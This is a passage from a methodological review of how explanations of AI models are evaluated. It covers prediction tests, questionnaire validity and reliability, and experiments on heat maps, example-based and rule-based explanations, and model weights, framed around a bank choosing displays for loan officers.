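Chance accuracy was .50. Baer and colleagues ran two tests for each comparison, because a non-significant difference between two groups would not show that they performed equally well. In the first, the researchers tested whether accuracy was lower with the less correct heat maps. In the second, a non-inferiority test, they checked whether they could rule out a drop of .10 (two extra mistakes in 20 trials) or more.

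Accuracy was .019 lower at 55% correctness than at 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of .070 to a rise of .032. Even the largest drop in that interval is smaller than the .10 margin, so they concluded that there was no meaningful difference. Accuracy was .066 lower at 85% correctness than at 100%, with an interval from a drop of .148 to a rise of .017. That interval includes both no change and a drop well beyond the margin, so this comparison was inconclusive.

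The main reason is that people in these two groups varied so much. Baer and colleagues had planned for a standard deviation of .173, but it was .237 with fully correct heat maps. If the true drop is .066, a study would need about 125 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The margin is a judgment about what matters. Two extra wrong predictions in 20 may be a sensible limit for a study of understanding, but the experiment does not link them to missed errors or bad loans. A bank would have to derive its own margin from the costs of its decisions.

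Participants' scores were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, which a guesser would manage less than 1% of the time. Many of the others were close to chance. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heat maps seem to have reduced the number of people who caught on, rather than making everyone slightly worse. A bank that saw only an average of .690 might expect every officer to benefit modestly, when some would benefit greatly and others hardly at all.

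Even people who predicted well often could not say what the AI was doing. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 14 of the 51 people with fully correct heat maps named the peaks and valleys. Of the 23 who predicted well, 12 named them, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern. Perhaps some had learned to associate a highlighted shape with a class but struggled to describe it. An officer who has to justify an override in writing would need to recognize the pattern and describe it.

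Participants' own ratings were a poor guide to how well they predicted. In the 55% group, where accuracy was near chance, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when heat maps were fully correct, with correlations between .28 and .43. Even in that group, the relationship held mainly among people who predicted well, though this comparison is exploratory and splits 51 people into two groups. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that students who rated an explanation more highly made better predictions with it.

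Every participant in Baer and colleagues' study saw a heat map, so the study shows what people lose as heat maps become less correct, but not whether a poor heat map is better or worse than none. Because the simulated AI was never wrong, the study also could not measure whether anyone would notice a mistake.

### Is prediction a minimum requirement?

Baer and colleagues acknowledge that people who can predict an AI will not necessarily make better decisions with it, but they call prediction a "minimal requirement". They argue that explanations are unlikely to improve decisions in practice if they do not help people predict the AI in a simple, controlled task. If they are right, the bank could use a cheap prediction test to discard weak explanations before paying for a study with loan officers.

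The argument is most convincing for explanations meant to work by teaching people how a model behaves. An officer who has learned that the model ignores seasonal income will know to distrust it when a farmer applies. If she is no better at predicting the model's outputs after weeks of seeing explanations, she probably has not learned this.

But an expert can also catch an error by knowing the right answer, whether or not she could have predicted the output. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, distinguish between knowing the truth about a case, knowing what the model will output, and knowing whether the model is wrong. They prove that, without assumptions about what people already know about the task, explanations can improve people's knowledge of what the model will output, but not their knowledge of the truth or of whether the model is wrong.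 Consistent with this, people in their experiments agreed with the model more often when the researchers kept them from using prior knowledge, and when an explanation matched what they already believed.

This proof complicates the minimum requirement. Baer and colleagues chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless, so that only the heat map could help. This isolates what people learn about the AI, but it excludes the knowledge an expert would use to recognize an error. An explanation that works only when combined with expertise could fail the test and still be useful at the bank.

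*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that experts caught a tool's errors without any explanation. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate, helped by a tool that scores each case's risk from 1 to 20. A fault made the tool miscalculate some scores. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30% of the rest. They could use information from the call itself and the county's records.

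This shows that overseers can correct errors without explanations, but not that they can do so without being able to predict the system, because nobody tested whether the workers could predict the scores. An experienced worker might have noticed that a score was lower than the tool usually gave such a family, which would be a kind of prediction. The study was also retrospective, and it counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have calculated, regardless of what later happened to the child.

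The same fault, which wrongly set some of the tool's inputs to zero, suggests a better counterexample. If the tool had displayed its inputs, a worker might have seen "previous referrals: 0" for a family with a long history and realized that the score was unreliable. She would have caught the error without becoming any better at predicting the tool's scores for other families. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that more information might have exposed the fault, but warn that workers might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

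Fok and Weld's argument about verification in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) supports the same conclusion. An explanation can help a person check one answer without teaching them how the model behaves in general. An explanation can therefore be useful without helping people predict the model's outputs, though such help may be a reasonable requirement for explanations meant to teach.

A failed test justifies discarding an explanation only if the test was large enough. In Hase and Bansal's study, Anchor explanations raised accuracy on the income data by 5 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval extended to a gain of almost 14 points, larger than LIME's estimated gain, so a bank that rejected Anchor on this evidence could be discarding the better method. Before rejecting Anchor, the bank should decide what gain would be worth having and run a test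 large enough to rule it out.

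## Checking what simulation scores and questionnaires measure

Prediction test scores do not show why some people did well, however many people take the test. A loan officer might predict the bank's model accurately because she understands it, or because she knows credit and the model is usually right. Psychologists face the same problem when they measure intelligence or anxiety, and psychometrics grew out of their attempts to solve it. The bank can use psychometric methods to check both a prediction test and the questionnaires that often accompany one. But psychologists designed most of these methods to compare people, while the bank wants to compare explanations.

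### Interpreting a score

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to defend a claim about what a test measures. It defines a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Anxiety is a construct, and so is understanding of a credit model. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the construct.

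A score can be useful even if nobody knows what construct it measures. In one of their examples, an employer does not care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but a block test may predict something he does care about. Similarly, if the bank knew from experience that explanations which raise prediction scores also reduce bad loans, it could use the scores without asking what they measure. Without that experience, it needs evidence both that the test measures understanding and that understanding helps officers decide.

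Cronbach and Meehl recommended working out what should be true if the test measures the construct, and then checking whether it is. People expected to have more of the attribute should score higher. For example, churchgoers should score higher on average than other people on a scale of attitudes toward the church. Likewise, the engineers who built the bank's model should do better on the prediction test than newly hired staff. Scores should also correlate with other measures of the same construct. If an expected correlation does not appear, either measure may be flawed, or the theory that connected them may be wrong.

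Prediction scores could not replace decision outcomes as the standard, because the bank cares about good lending decisions for their own sake. A new measure can sometimes become more trustworthy than the one used to check it. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of the thermometer, which people first valued because it agreed with what felt hot and now trust more than touch. Thermometers could replace touch because both are signs of temperature.

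In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Researchers who study explanations have not settled on what to measure. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examines 82 user studies and attributes the absence of a common framework partly to competing definitions of the same qualities and partly to a lack of guidance on which qualities matter most.

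The psychologist Samuel Messick described two threats to construct validity. Construct underrepresentation means a test leaves out part of what it should cover. Construct-irrelevant variance means scores differ for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of both from trials of AI tools. A test might cover only the part of a job that AI makes easier, or AI might raise people's scores by making their answers longer and more fluent.

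Both threats can affect prediction tests. Irrelevant variance enters when a LIME display gives away the output, because people can score well by adding up the weights. If the model makes no mistakes during the test, the scores cannot reflect whether people know how it fails, which is underrepresentation.

Sometimes a researcher can avoid one threat only by accepting the other. Balancing the test cases between right and wrong outputs keeps knowledge of credit from inflating a score meant to measure how well participants understand the model. But if the score is meant to measure how ready they are to oversee the model, balancing the cases makes the test too narrow. The bank has to decide which of these to measure before it chooses the cases.

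### Reliability and measurement error

Reliability is the share of the variance in people's scores that reflects lasting differences between them rather than chance, such as lucky guesses. If a prediction test has a reliability of .60, chance accounts for the other 40% of the variance.

Longer tests are more reliable because good and bad luck tend to cancel out over many items. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of a test that is k times as long, where r is the reliability of the original:

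new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If a 20-item test has a reliability of .60, a 40-item test made of similar items should have a reliability of

2 × .60 / (1 + .60) = .75.

Reaching .80 would take about 53 items, and each one costs the officers time.

Measurement error also makes correlations look weaker than they are. Suppose 50 officers take a prediction test with a reliability of .60 and a decision test with a reliability of .50, and their scores correlate at .30. To estimate what the correlation would be without measurement error, a researcher divides it by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

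.30 / √(.60 × .50) ≈ .55

This correction, called the correction for attenuation, helps the bank judge how closely the two skills are related. It does not make the prediction test better at identifying good decision-makers, because the bank would still have to choose them by their actual scores, which contain measurement error. The correction also increases uncertainty. With 50 officers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .02 to .53 for the observed correlation and from about .04 to .97 for the corrected one, even if the bank knows both reliabilities exactly.

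A test's reliability can differ between groups because it depends on how much the people in each group differ. In Baer and colleagues' study, the means and standard deviations imply a reliability of about .85 among people with fully correct heat maps and about .21 in the 55% group, assuming all 20 trials were equally hard.

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) makes this point about benchmarks for AI agents, where raters may agree perfectly because they all judge the same distorted material. Scores on a prediction test could be just as consistent if the test gives away the output.

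### Separating the construct from the method

Two questionnaires may correlate because they measure the same attribute or only because both are questionnaires. For example, someone who tends to agree with any statement will score high on both. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed distinguishing these explanations by measuring at least two attributes with at least two methods. Different methods of measuring the same attribute should agree (convergent evidence), while measures of different attributes should not agree too closely (discriminant evidence).

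One of the reanalyzed studies, from 1934, measured courtesy and honesty in schoolchildren through ratings by other pupils and through a word-association test. The pupils' ratings of courtesy correlated at .74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only .13 with courtesy on the word-association test. The pupils may have been reporting whether they liked a child in general, a common problem with ratings that psychologists call a halo effect.

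Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, found a similar pattern in a study of explanations. They developed a six-item questionnaire about how predictable a system seems, with statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." They then showed 200 online workers 20 outputs, half of them wrong, from a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The workers predicted the program's outputs for new sentences, then filled in the new questionnaire and several established ones.

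| Perceived predictability compared with | Method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the system's transparency, understandability and predictability | Questionnaire | .86 |
| Trust in the system | Questionnaire | .56 |
| Accuracy in predicting the system's outputs | Performance test | .05 |

Perceived predictability correlated much more strongly with trust, a different attribute measured by the same method, than with people's actual ability to predict the system. Measurement error cannot explain this difference. The questionnaire had a reliability of about .87, and even if the prediction test had a reliability of only .50, the correlation between perceived predictability and actual ability would be about .08 after correcting for measurement error.

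Changes to the system also affected ratings and accuracy differently. Workers who saw heat maps rated the program as more predictable than those who saw bar charts of the same word weights, but the type of explanation made no significant difference to workers' accuracy. When the researchers added random noise to the program's word scores, accuracy fell but the ratings did not change significantly. With only 25 workers in each condition, the study could have missed small effects. Still, a bank that used this questionnaire to choose a display would pick heat maps without any evidence that they help officers predict the model.

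Schuff and colleagues intended the questionnaire to measure how predictable a system feels, which they consider a separate part of a person's understanding, so they do not regard this as a failure. In a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and adjusted for trust and other factors, higher ratings went with somewhat better predictions, while people who trusted the program more made worse predictions. These results are tentative because the researchers found no significant link in a similar model that used accuracy to predict the ratings.

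The questionnaire worked better in an earlier study with an imaginary system that sorted colored shapes into two classes. People gave lower ratings to versions that behaved inconsistently or came with few examples. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people reading restaurant reviews relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook it for knowledge of the program. If so, loan officers may be especially likely to overrate how well they can predict a credit model, because they have their own strong opinions about who will repay.

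The bank could run a small version of Campbell and Fiske's check by testing how well officers predict the model and how well they spot its errors, and by asking them to rate themselves on both skills. If the two self-ratings agree with each other more than with the matching tests, they probably reflect a general feeling about the model. More elaborate statistical models exist for larger sets of measures, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that they often fail to converge on an answer and that researchers disagree about how to specify them.

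### What explanation questionnaires have been shown to measure

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, defining satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Researchers still use the scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reprints the version its participants answered, which has eight statements about matters such as whether the explanations are complete and sufficiently detailed. In the last one, people agree or disagree that the explanations let them judge when to trust the model. A high score on that item shows only that people believe they can judge this, though a bank might take it as evidence of good oversight.

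Hoffman and colleagues first asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers whether each proposed item was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. They dropped one item, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. Average agreement on the items, measured on an index from −1 to 1, was between .43 and .60 depending on the group of respondents. The recommended minimum was .50. The standard index counts only "essential" answers, but Hoffman and colleagues also counted "useful" ones, which made a high value easier to reach.

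They also report a Cronbach's alpha of .86. Alpha estimates reliability from how closely people's answers to different items agree. This figure seems to come from the same 35 people, who were judging the items and not rating an explanation. (The reported average correlation between items, .71, would imply an alpha of about .95, so one of the two figures may be wrong.)

Finally, eight volunteers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as how cruise control works. The bad explanations were sparse and contained errors and irrelevant details. Ratings of the good ones were about 1.5 standard deviations higher, but with so few raters the difference was not significant at the 5% level. Hoffman and colleagues called this a test of discriminant validity. Discriminant evidence in Campbell and Fiske's sense would have to show that satisfaction differs from something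 else, such as trust or liking. The ratings show at most that people prefer good explanations to conspicuously bad ones, which is weak support for the scale's validity.

An explanation that sounds reasonable but contains nothing useful is harder to recognize. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) call such explanations placebic, a term from earlier research on how people respond to empty excuses. They asked 189 people to choose when hypothetical retirees should start claiming Social Security, the US public pension, to receive the highest total payout. After each of ten practice scenarios, everyone saw the best answer. One group also read an informative explanation, another read text that added no new information, and the third saw only the answer. All three groups then worked through ten new scenarios without explanations.

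People who had read informative explanations made smaller errors on the new scenarios than people who had read empty ones (p = .0025), but not significantly smaller errors than people who had read no explanation (p = .073). They also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. Yet people rated the informative and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

Shymanski and colleagues wrote their own short questionnaire, so their study did not directly test the Explanation Satisfaction Scale. But it does show that people can be satisfied with an explanation from which they learn nothing. Researchers using a satisfaction scale as evidence of learning should therefore include a placebo explanation and check that it receives lower ratings.

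Several scales may all provide the same kind of evidence. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare two kinds of explanation for a system that identifies fake product reviews. One highlighted words in the review, and the other listed reasons written by a language model. Participants rated which was better on understandability, satisfaction, trust, decision support, persuasiveness and cognitive load (the mental effort required).

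Each of the six scales was internally consistent, with alphas between .71 and .88, but five of them were nearly impossible to tell apart statistically. The estimated correlations among these five, adjusted for measurement error, ranged from .87 to .99, with a correlation of .99 between satisfaction and understandability. Only cognitive load was distinct, correlating at .21 to .35 with the others.

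The written explanations did significantly better on all six scales, but five of those results are nearly duplicates of one another. Naveed and colleagues suggest a halo effect and advise caution about differences between the scales. The questionnaire format probably contributed, because a participant who preferred written explanations could choose them on every item without thinking about each quality separately. The researchers did not measure how well participants identified fake reviews, so a high score for decision support is not evidence of better decisions. They also did not check whether the written reasons matched how the system worked.

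### Differences between people and differences between explanations

Even a prediction test that passed all these checks might not help the bank choose an explanation. Campbell and Fiske drew their method from research on individual differences, which tests whether people who score high on one measure also score high on another. The bank needs to know whether an explanation that raises one score also raises the other. An explanation can raise only one of them even when the same people tend to score high on both.

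Suppose four loan officers take a prediction test and a decision test, both with and without an explanation, using new cases each time. The numbers below are invented and show the percentage of correct answers.

| Officer | Prediction, without | Prediction, with | Decisions, without | Decisions, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 65 | 70 | 71 |
| B | 65 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| C | 75 | 85 | 80 | 79 |
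| D | 85 | 95 | 84 | 85 |
| **Average** | **70** | **80** | **77** | **77** |

Officers who predict the model better also make better decisions, whether or not they have the explanation. The correlation between the two scores is above .97 in both conditions and .90 when the bank pools all the results. But the explanation raises prediction scores by 10 points without changing the average decision score.

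This could happen if years of lending experience help officers both predict the model's outputs and judge applicants. Experience would then produce the correlation. The explanation taught the officers something about the model, but it did not give them more experience. To infer from the correlation that the explanation will improve decisions, the bank would have to assume that the explanation changes whatever makes officer D better than officer A.

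If all four officers were equally skilled, their scores within each condition would differ only by chance, and the correlation between scores on the two tests would be about zero. An explanation could still raise everyone's scores on both tests. The strength of the correlation between people is therefore no reason to accept or reject a prediction test.

The usual standards of reliability can mislead the bank for the same reason. The bank wants to measure differences in skill when it compares officers, but those differences are noise that widens the confidence intervals when it compares explanations. If everyone in a group had the same true skill, the test's reliability within that group would be zero, but the effect of an explanation would be easier to detect. The bank should check that the difference between explanations holds up with new officers and new cases, rather than require a reliability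 of .80.

Researchers could also ask whether the officers whose predictions improve most with an explanation are those whose decisions improve most. This is closer to the bank's question, but individual improvements are hard to measure because each one contains the errors of two scores. If the scores with and without the explanation each have a reliability of .60, have equal variances and correlate at .40, the reliability of their difference is only (.60 − .40) / (1 − .40), or about .33. Even a strong result would describe only how officers differ in their response to one explanation. To find out whether explanations that raise prediction scores tend to improve decisions, researchers have to measure the effects of many explanations on both. Medical statisticians have developed tests for this purpose.

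For the bank, Schuff and colleagues' experimental results matter more than their correlations. Ratings had a near-zero correlation with accuracy, so the bank should not use the questionnaire to identify the officers who predict the model best. The comparison between heat maps and bar charts is directly relevant to the bank's choice of explanation, because it shows that changing the display can change the ratings without a detectable change in accuracy.

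### Valid tests and justified uses

In 2004, the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They objected to Cronbach, Meehl and Messick's treatment of validity as a judgment about evidence. On their definition, validity is a property of the test itself, so it does not depend on how well anyone has argued for it.

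This objection is about what produces the scores, which a table of correlations may not show. Explanation researchers can often find out by experiment. For example, they can vary how much people learn about a model without changing what they know about credit, then check whether their prediction scores change. Shymanski and colleagues varied how informative explanations were and satisfaction ratings stayed the same, which is evidence against using those ratings to measure learning.

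Defenders of the older view, including Michael Kane, who developed the argument-based approach to validation, reply that people use test scores to make decisions and that each use needs its own justification. A thermometer can measure a patient's temperature accurately without showing whether she needs surgery. Researchers also cannot directly observe that an attribute causes a score, so they have to use evidence to argue that it does.

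The bank can accept both positions. Borsboom's definition suits the claim that a prediction test measures understanding of the model, and an experiment could support that claim. But even if the test were valid in his sense, the four officers in the table would still make no better decisions with the explanation, so the bank has to measure decisions before it can claim that the explanation improves them.

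## Comparing simulation and decision results on the same task

Researchers can check whether prediction tests forecast decisions by using the same explanations of the same cases in a prediction test and a decision test. Buçinca and colleagues did this with photographs of meals. Some participants predicted what a simulated AI would decide about each meal, while others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. The evidence from this study that prediction tests mislead is weaker for accuracy than for people's preferences, although the results are often taken as proof.

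### The two food experiments

The question was always whether fat made up at least a stated share of the nutrients on the plate. Example-based explanations showed participants four other plates that the AI treated as similar, while rule-based explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognized. Both could expose the AI's mistakes. In one case it confused churros and chocolate sauce with sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, and in another it listed avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets.

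Each participant judged 24 plates, and those who saw explanations got examples for half of them and rules for the other half. The AI was right 75% of the time, so it made six errors, three in each half.

The prediction experiment kept 183 of the 200 online workers recruited. They saw the plate, its true fat content and the explanation, and answered "What will the AI decide?" The decision experiment kept 102 of 113 workers. Eighteen worked without the AI, 19 saw only its recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations.

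| | Examples | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in predicting the AI | .64 | .64 |
| Accuracy in predicting the AI when its explanation was wrong | .40 | .41 |
| Decision accuracy when the AI was right | .78 | .81 |
| Decision accuracy when the AI was wrong | .63 | .48 |
| Share preferring this kind after predicting | 62% | 38% |
| Share preferring this kind after deciding | 37% | 63% |

People predicted the AI's answers equally well with either explanation, but the share of its errors they caught was 15 percentage points higher with examples. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 26 points for that difference. Each person saw only three errors with each kind of explanation, so the difference amounts to about one extra error caught for every two people.

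Signal detection measures suggest that examples made people both better at telling the AI's errors from its correct outputs and readier to override it. Here, a hit is a correct answer when the AI was wrong, and a false override is a wrong answer when the AI was right. Sensitivity (d′) was about 1.10 with examples and 0.83 with rules. Bias (c) was 0.22 with examples and 0.46 with rules, and a lower value means people were readier to override. These are rough figures calculated from group averages.

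Overall decision accuracy was .74 with explanations and .68 with the recommendation alone. The AI alone would have scored .75, so people with explanations did no better than if they had accepted every recommendation. The evidence that explanations beat a bare recommendation is weaker than the reported p-value of .02 suggests, because the test apparently treated 2,016 answers from only 84 people as independent.

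After predicting the AI's output, most participants said they would prefer the example-based system for evaluating food, but after making actual decisions, most preferred the rule-based one. In the decision experiment, 68% also called the rule-based system more helpful, although participants had caught fewer errors with it.

After the prediction task, people therefore preferred the explanation that was better for catching errors. In this case, a bank would have chosen the better display by asking the prediction-task participants which they liked, rather than the decision-makers. Neither group's preference deserves much weight on this evidence, but the reversal does not show that the prediction task was the worse basis for choosing a display.

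### Why attention might explain the difference

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task forces people to pay attention to explanations that they can ignore when making a decision. People have to consider which foods the AI identified on a plate to predict its answer, but they can decide whether the plate is fatty by looking at the food and glancing at the recommendation. A loan officer with a queue of applications can also ignore the explanation.

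People who predicted the AI's decisions rated the rules as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people who were free to skip the rules often did, and relied on the AI's recommendation instead. These people may also have taken the harder explanation as a sign that the AI was competent, which would explain why they trusted it more.

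A small third study seems to support this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the food decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction experiment, and ten found them easier to understand. Having to talk about the explanations may have made participants focus on them.

But graduate students in a laboratory differ from online workers in other ways, and might have preferred examples even if they had worked in silence. The study also complicates the finding about errors, because participants said that mistakes were easier to spot with examples, yet agreed with the AI's mistakes more often when they had examples. This would make sense if close attention removed the disadvantage of rules, but eleven people are too few to establish that.

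The two online experiments differed in more than the attention they required. People knew the true fat content in the prediction experiment, and the explanations in the decision experiment also stated the AI's recommendation. One experiment paid $2 and the other $5. Any of these differences could have affected what people preferred. To isolate the effect of attention, researchers would have to keep the decision task the same and randomly require some people to answer a question about the explanation before deciding.

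If the attention account is right, a bank could improve oversight by changing when staff see the AI's recommendation, as well as by changing the explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people decided most accurately when they had to give a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

### What the prediction test missed

Explanations using examples and rules did equally well on the prediction test and nearly equally well on overall decision accuracy. When right and wrong recommendations are combined, accuracy was about .74 with examples and .73 with rules, a difference that was not significant. Judged by average accuracy alone, the two experiments agree. How much the difference on wrong recommendations matters depends on how often the deployed AI is wrong and how serious its errors are.

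A tie in the prediction test could still mislead the bank into concluding that the choice of explanation does not matter. It might then pick the cheaper display, or the one its officers like better. In the food task, picking the better-liked display would have lowered the share of errors caught from 63% to 48%.

The design of the test is a more likely reason for the tie than a shortage of participants. With 183 people each making three predictions on wrong explanations of each kind, the margin of error on the difference would be around 6 points, small enough to detect a gap like the one in decisions.

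Participants could see the true fat content and the AI was usually right, so they would have scored about 75% by always giving the true answer. They scored 64%. When the explanation was wrong, they predicted the AI's answer less often than chance. Neither kind of explanation seems to have taught them much about the AI, and two explanations that teach little will produce similar scores. The experiment had no group that made predictions without explanations, so we can't tell whether either kind helped.

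If the food test had used balanced cases, as Hase and Bansal's test did, it might have distinguished between the two explanations. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence about better-designed prediction tests.

Comparing only two explanations also cannot show whether prediction scores and decision outcomes generally rise together, because any two points lie on a line, and the prediction scores here did not differ.

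The participants also lacked skill at the task. Without the AI, they were right 46% of the time on a yes-or-no question, no better than guessing, so examples may have helped them notice things that a dietitian would have seen anyway. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same setup, and the same main results were significant. This makes it less likely that the difference in error-catching was a fluke, but it cannot show whether the difference would hold for experts or for a different decision.

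### When better prediction went with worse correction

Two of the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer a closer comparison because they tested simulation and decisions with the same people and the same apartments. For each apartment, participants guessed what price the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves.

The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and participants either saw their weights or did not. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the display differed. The first experiment had 1,250 participants. The second repeated it with 750 more and with prices scaled down to typical US levels.

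People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices much better than everyone else, but this did not help them price ordinary apartments. Their estimates were as far from their model's as those of people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had followed their model more closely.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People corrected this mistake less when they could see the model's weights. A prediction test would have favored one of the two models whose serious mistake people corrected least, because that model was the easiest to predict. In a milder case, with two bathrooms, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved away from the model's price.

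Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues propose two causes for this result. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout, or people may have anchored, which means staying close to a number one has just considered. People who understood the two-feature model could work out its inflated price, then made their own estimate with that figure still on the screen. People who could not see the weights often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower figure and anchored on that. Inattention to the model cannot explain the result, because everyone had to think about what it would predict before making an estimate.

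If anchoring was a cause, being able to predict the model directly harmed people's decisions. The later experiments suggest that anchoring was not the only cause. In the third, 1,000 people priced every apartment before they learned about the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people were not asked to predict the model, which removed that source of anchoring, but those who saw the weights were again worse at correcting mistakes. This disadvantage largely disappeared only when a message pointed out an apartment's unusual layout. People seem to correct the model better when something directs their attention to the apartment, whereas a prediction task directs it to the model.

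The two measures agreed about the worst display. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at predicting the model and also made the largest errors in pricing ordinary apartments. This held in the first two experiments, though the researchers noticed it only when they went back over the results. A bank could have used a prediction test to rule out the worst display here, but it would have been misled if it had used the test to find the best display for catching errors.

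The model's mistakes in these experiments all involved overpricing extra bathrooms. The three-bathroom apartment was invented and had no true sale price, so a correction counted as good if it was well below the model's estimate. Seeing a model's weights might help more when someone overrides it because of a missing fact or a corrupted input.

### Comparing computed metrics with people's results

If computed metrics predicted how people perform, the bank could screen hundreds of explanations at almost no cost.

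*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared a measure of heat-map quality with people's accuracy on a task close to oversight. The researchers showed 320 online workers photographs with an image classifier's label and confidence score, and asked whether the label was correct. Some workers also saw a heat map, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. For two kinds of heat map, the researchers calculated how well the highlighted area matched a hand-drawn box around the object. The correlations between this match and workers' accuracy ranged from −.12 to .22.

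These correlations are weaker evidence against the scores than they appear. The researchers calculated them only for photographs that the classifier had labeled correctly, because the boxes marked the true object, so they cannot show whether maps with better scores help people catch errors. Also, only about two people judged each photograph with each explanation, so luck had a large effect on the accuracy recorded for any one photograph and could have made a real relationship look much weaker than it was.

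A comparison between the displays is more convincing. One of the heat maps came from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a photograph without using the classifier. On everyday objects, workers with this map were right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% for those with Grad-CAM maps of the classifier and 72.4% for those with no explanation. If a map with no information about the classifier works as well as one that has it, measuring how closely a map reflects the classifier is unlikely to predict how well people decide with it.

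Similar photographs raised accuracy on everyday objects to 76.1%. But when people checked labels of dog breeds, the photographs lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%, probably because most people cannot tell similar breeds apart. The advantage of examples in the food experiment may also depend on how easily people can see that two pictures show different things. Similar photographs also did better than Grad-CAM in a test with only 11 machine-learning researchers, but these researchers knew the explanation methods well and again labeled everyday objects.

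Colin and colleagues compared a computed metric, Deletion, with how accurately people predicted a classifier's output, not with how well they made decisions. Deletion removes the pixels that a heat map highlights most strongly and records how far the classifier's score falls. Across six heat-map methods and three image tasks, methods that did better on Deletion did not help people predict the classifier more accurately. The relationship was weak and possibly inverse.

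The rankings also changed from one prediction task to another. A method called Saliency was among the least helpful for the model that separated huskies from wolves, but it tied for the most helpful on leaves. Grad-CAM was the best on huskies but only average on leaves. Calculated from the published scores, the correlation between the two tasks is about .18 across the six methods, although six are too few for a reliable estimate. Since the ranking changed between two prediction tasks, a bank has reason to doubt that it would hold for a different kind of task, such as deciding who gets a loan.

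Computed metrics, questionnaires and tests of ability can each favor a different explanation of the same model. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested three heat-map methods with 166 graduates in information and communication technology. Participants estimated what share of images in a category the classifier would get right, then judged which of six new images it would label correctly. Judging whether a classifier will be right is closer to oversight than predicting its label, but the participants made no decision of their own.

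With Grad-CAM, participants' estimates of the classifier's accuracy were off by 18 points on average, compared with 20 for Guided Backpropagation and 21 for LIME. Participants misjudged 37% of individual images with Grad-CAM, 39% with Guided Backpropagation and 40% with LIME, where guessing would give about 50%. Satisfaction and trust ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. Guided Backpropagation had the best values on four of the seven computed metrics. A developer would therefore have chosen Guided Backpropagation based on the metrics and Grad-CAM based on the ability tests, and would have had no reason to prefer any of the three based on the questionnaires.

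Kares and colleagues also checked whether better metric values went with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy within each explanation method. Twelve of the 21 tests were significant, but in seven of those, better metric values went with worse estimates. For instance, people estimated accuracy better when Grad-CAM or LIME maps were less stable under small changes to the image. These relationships may be accidents of the 12 image categories in the study. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between categories, which makes significant results too easy to obtain.

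Baer and colleagues point out that a weak correlation in comparisons of this kind does not show that correctness is unimportant, because heat-map methods also differ in how detailed and cluttered their maps look. A correct but cluttered map may help as little as a clear but inaccurate one.

### Where the two kinds of result agree

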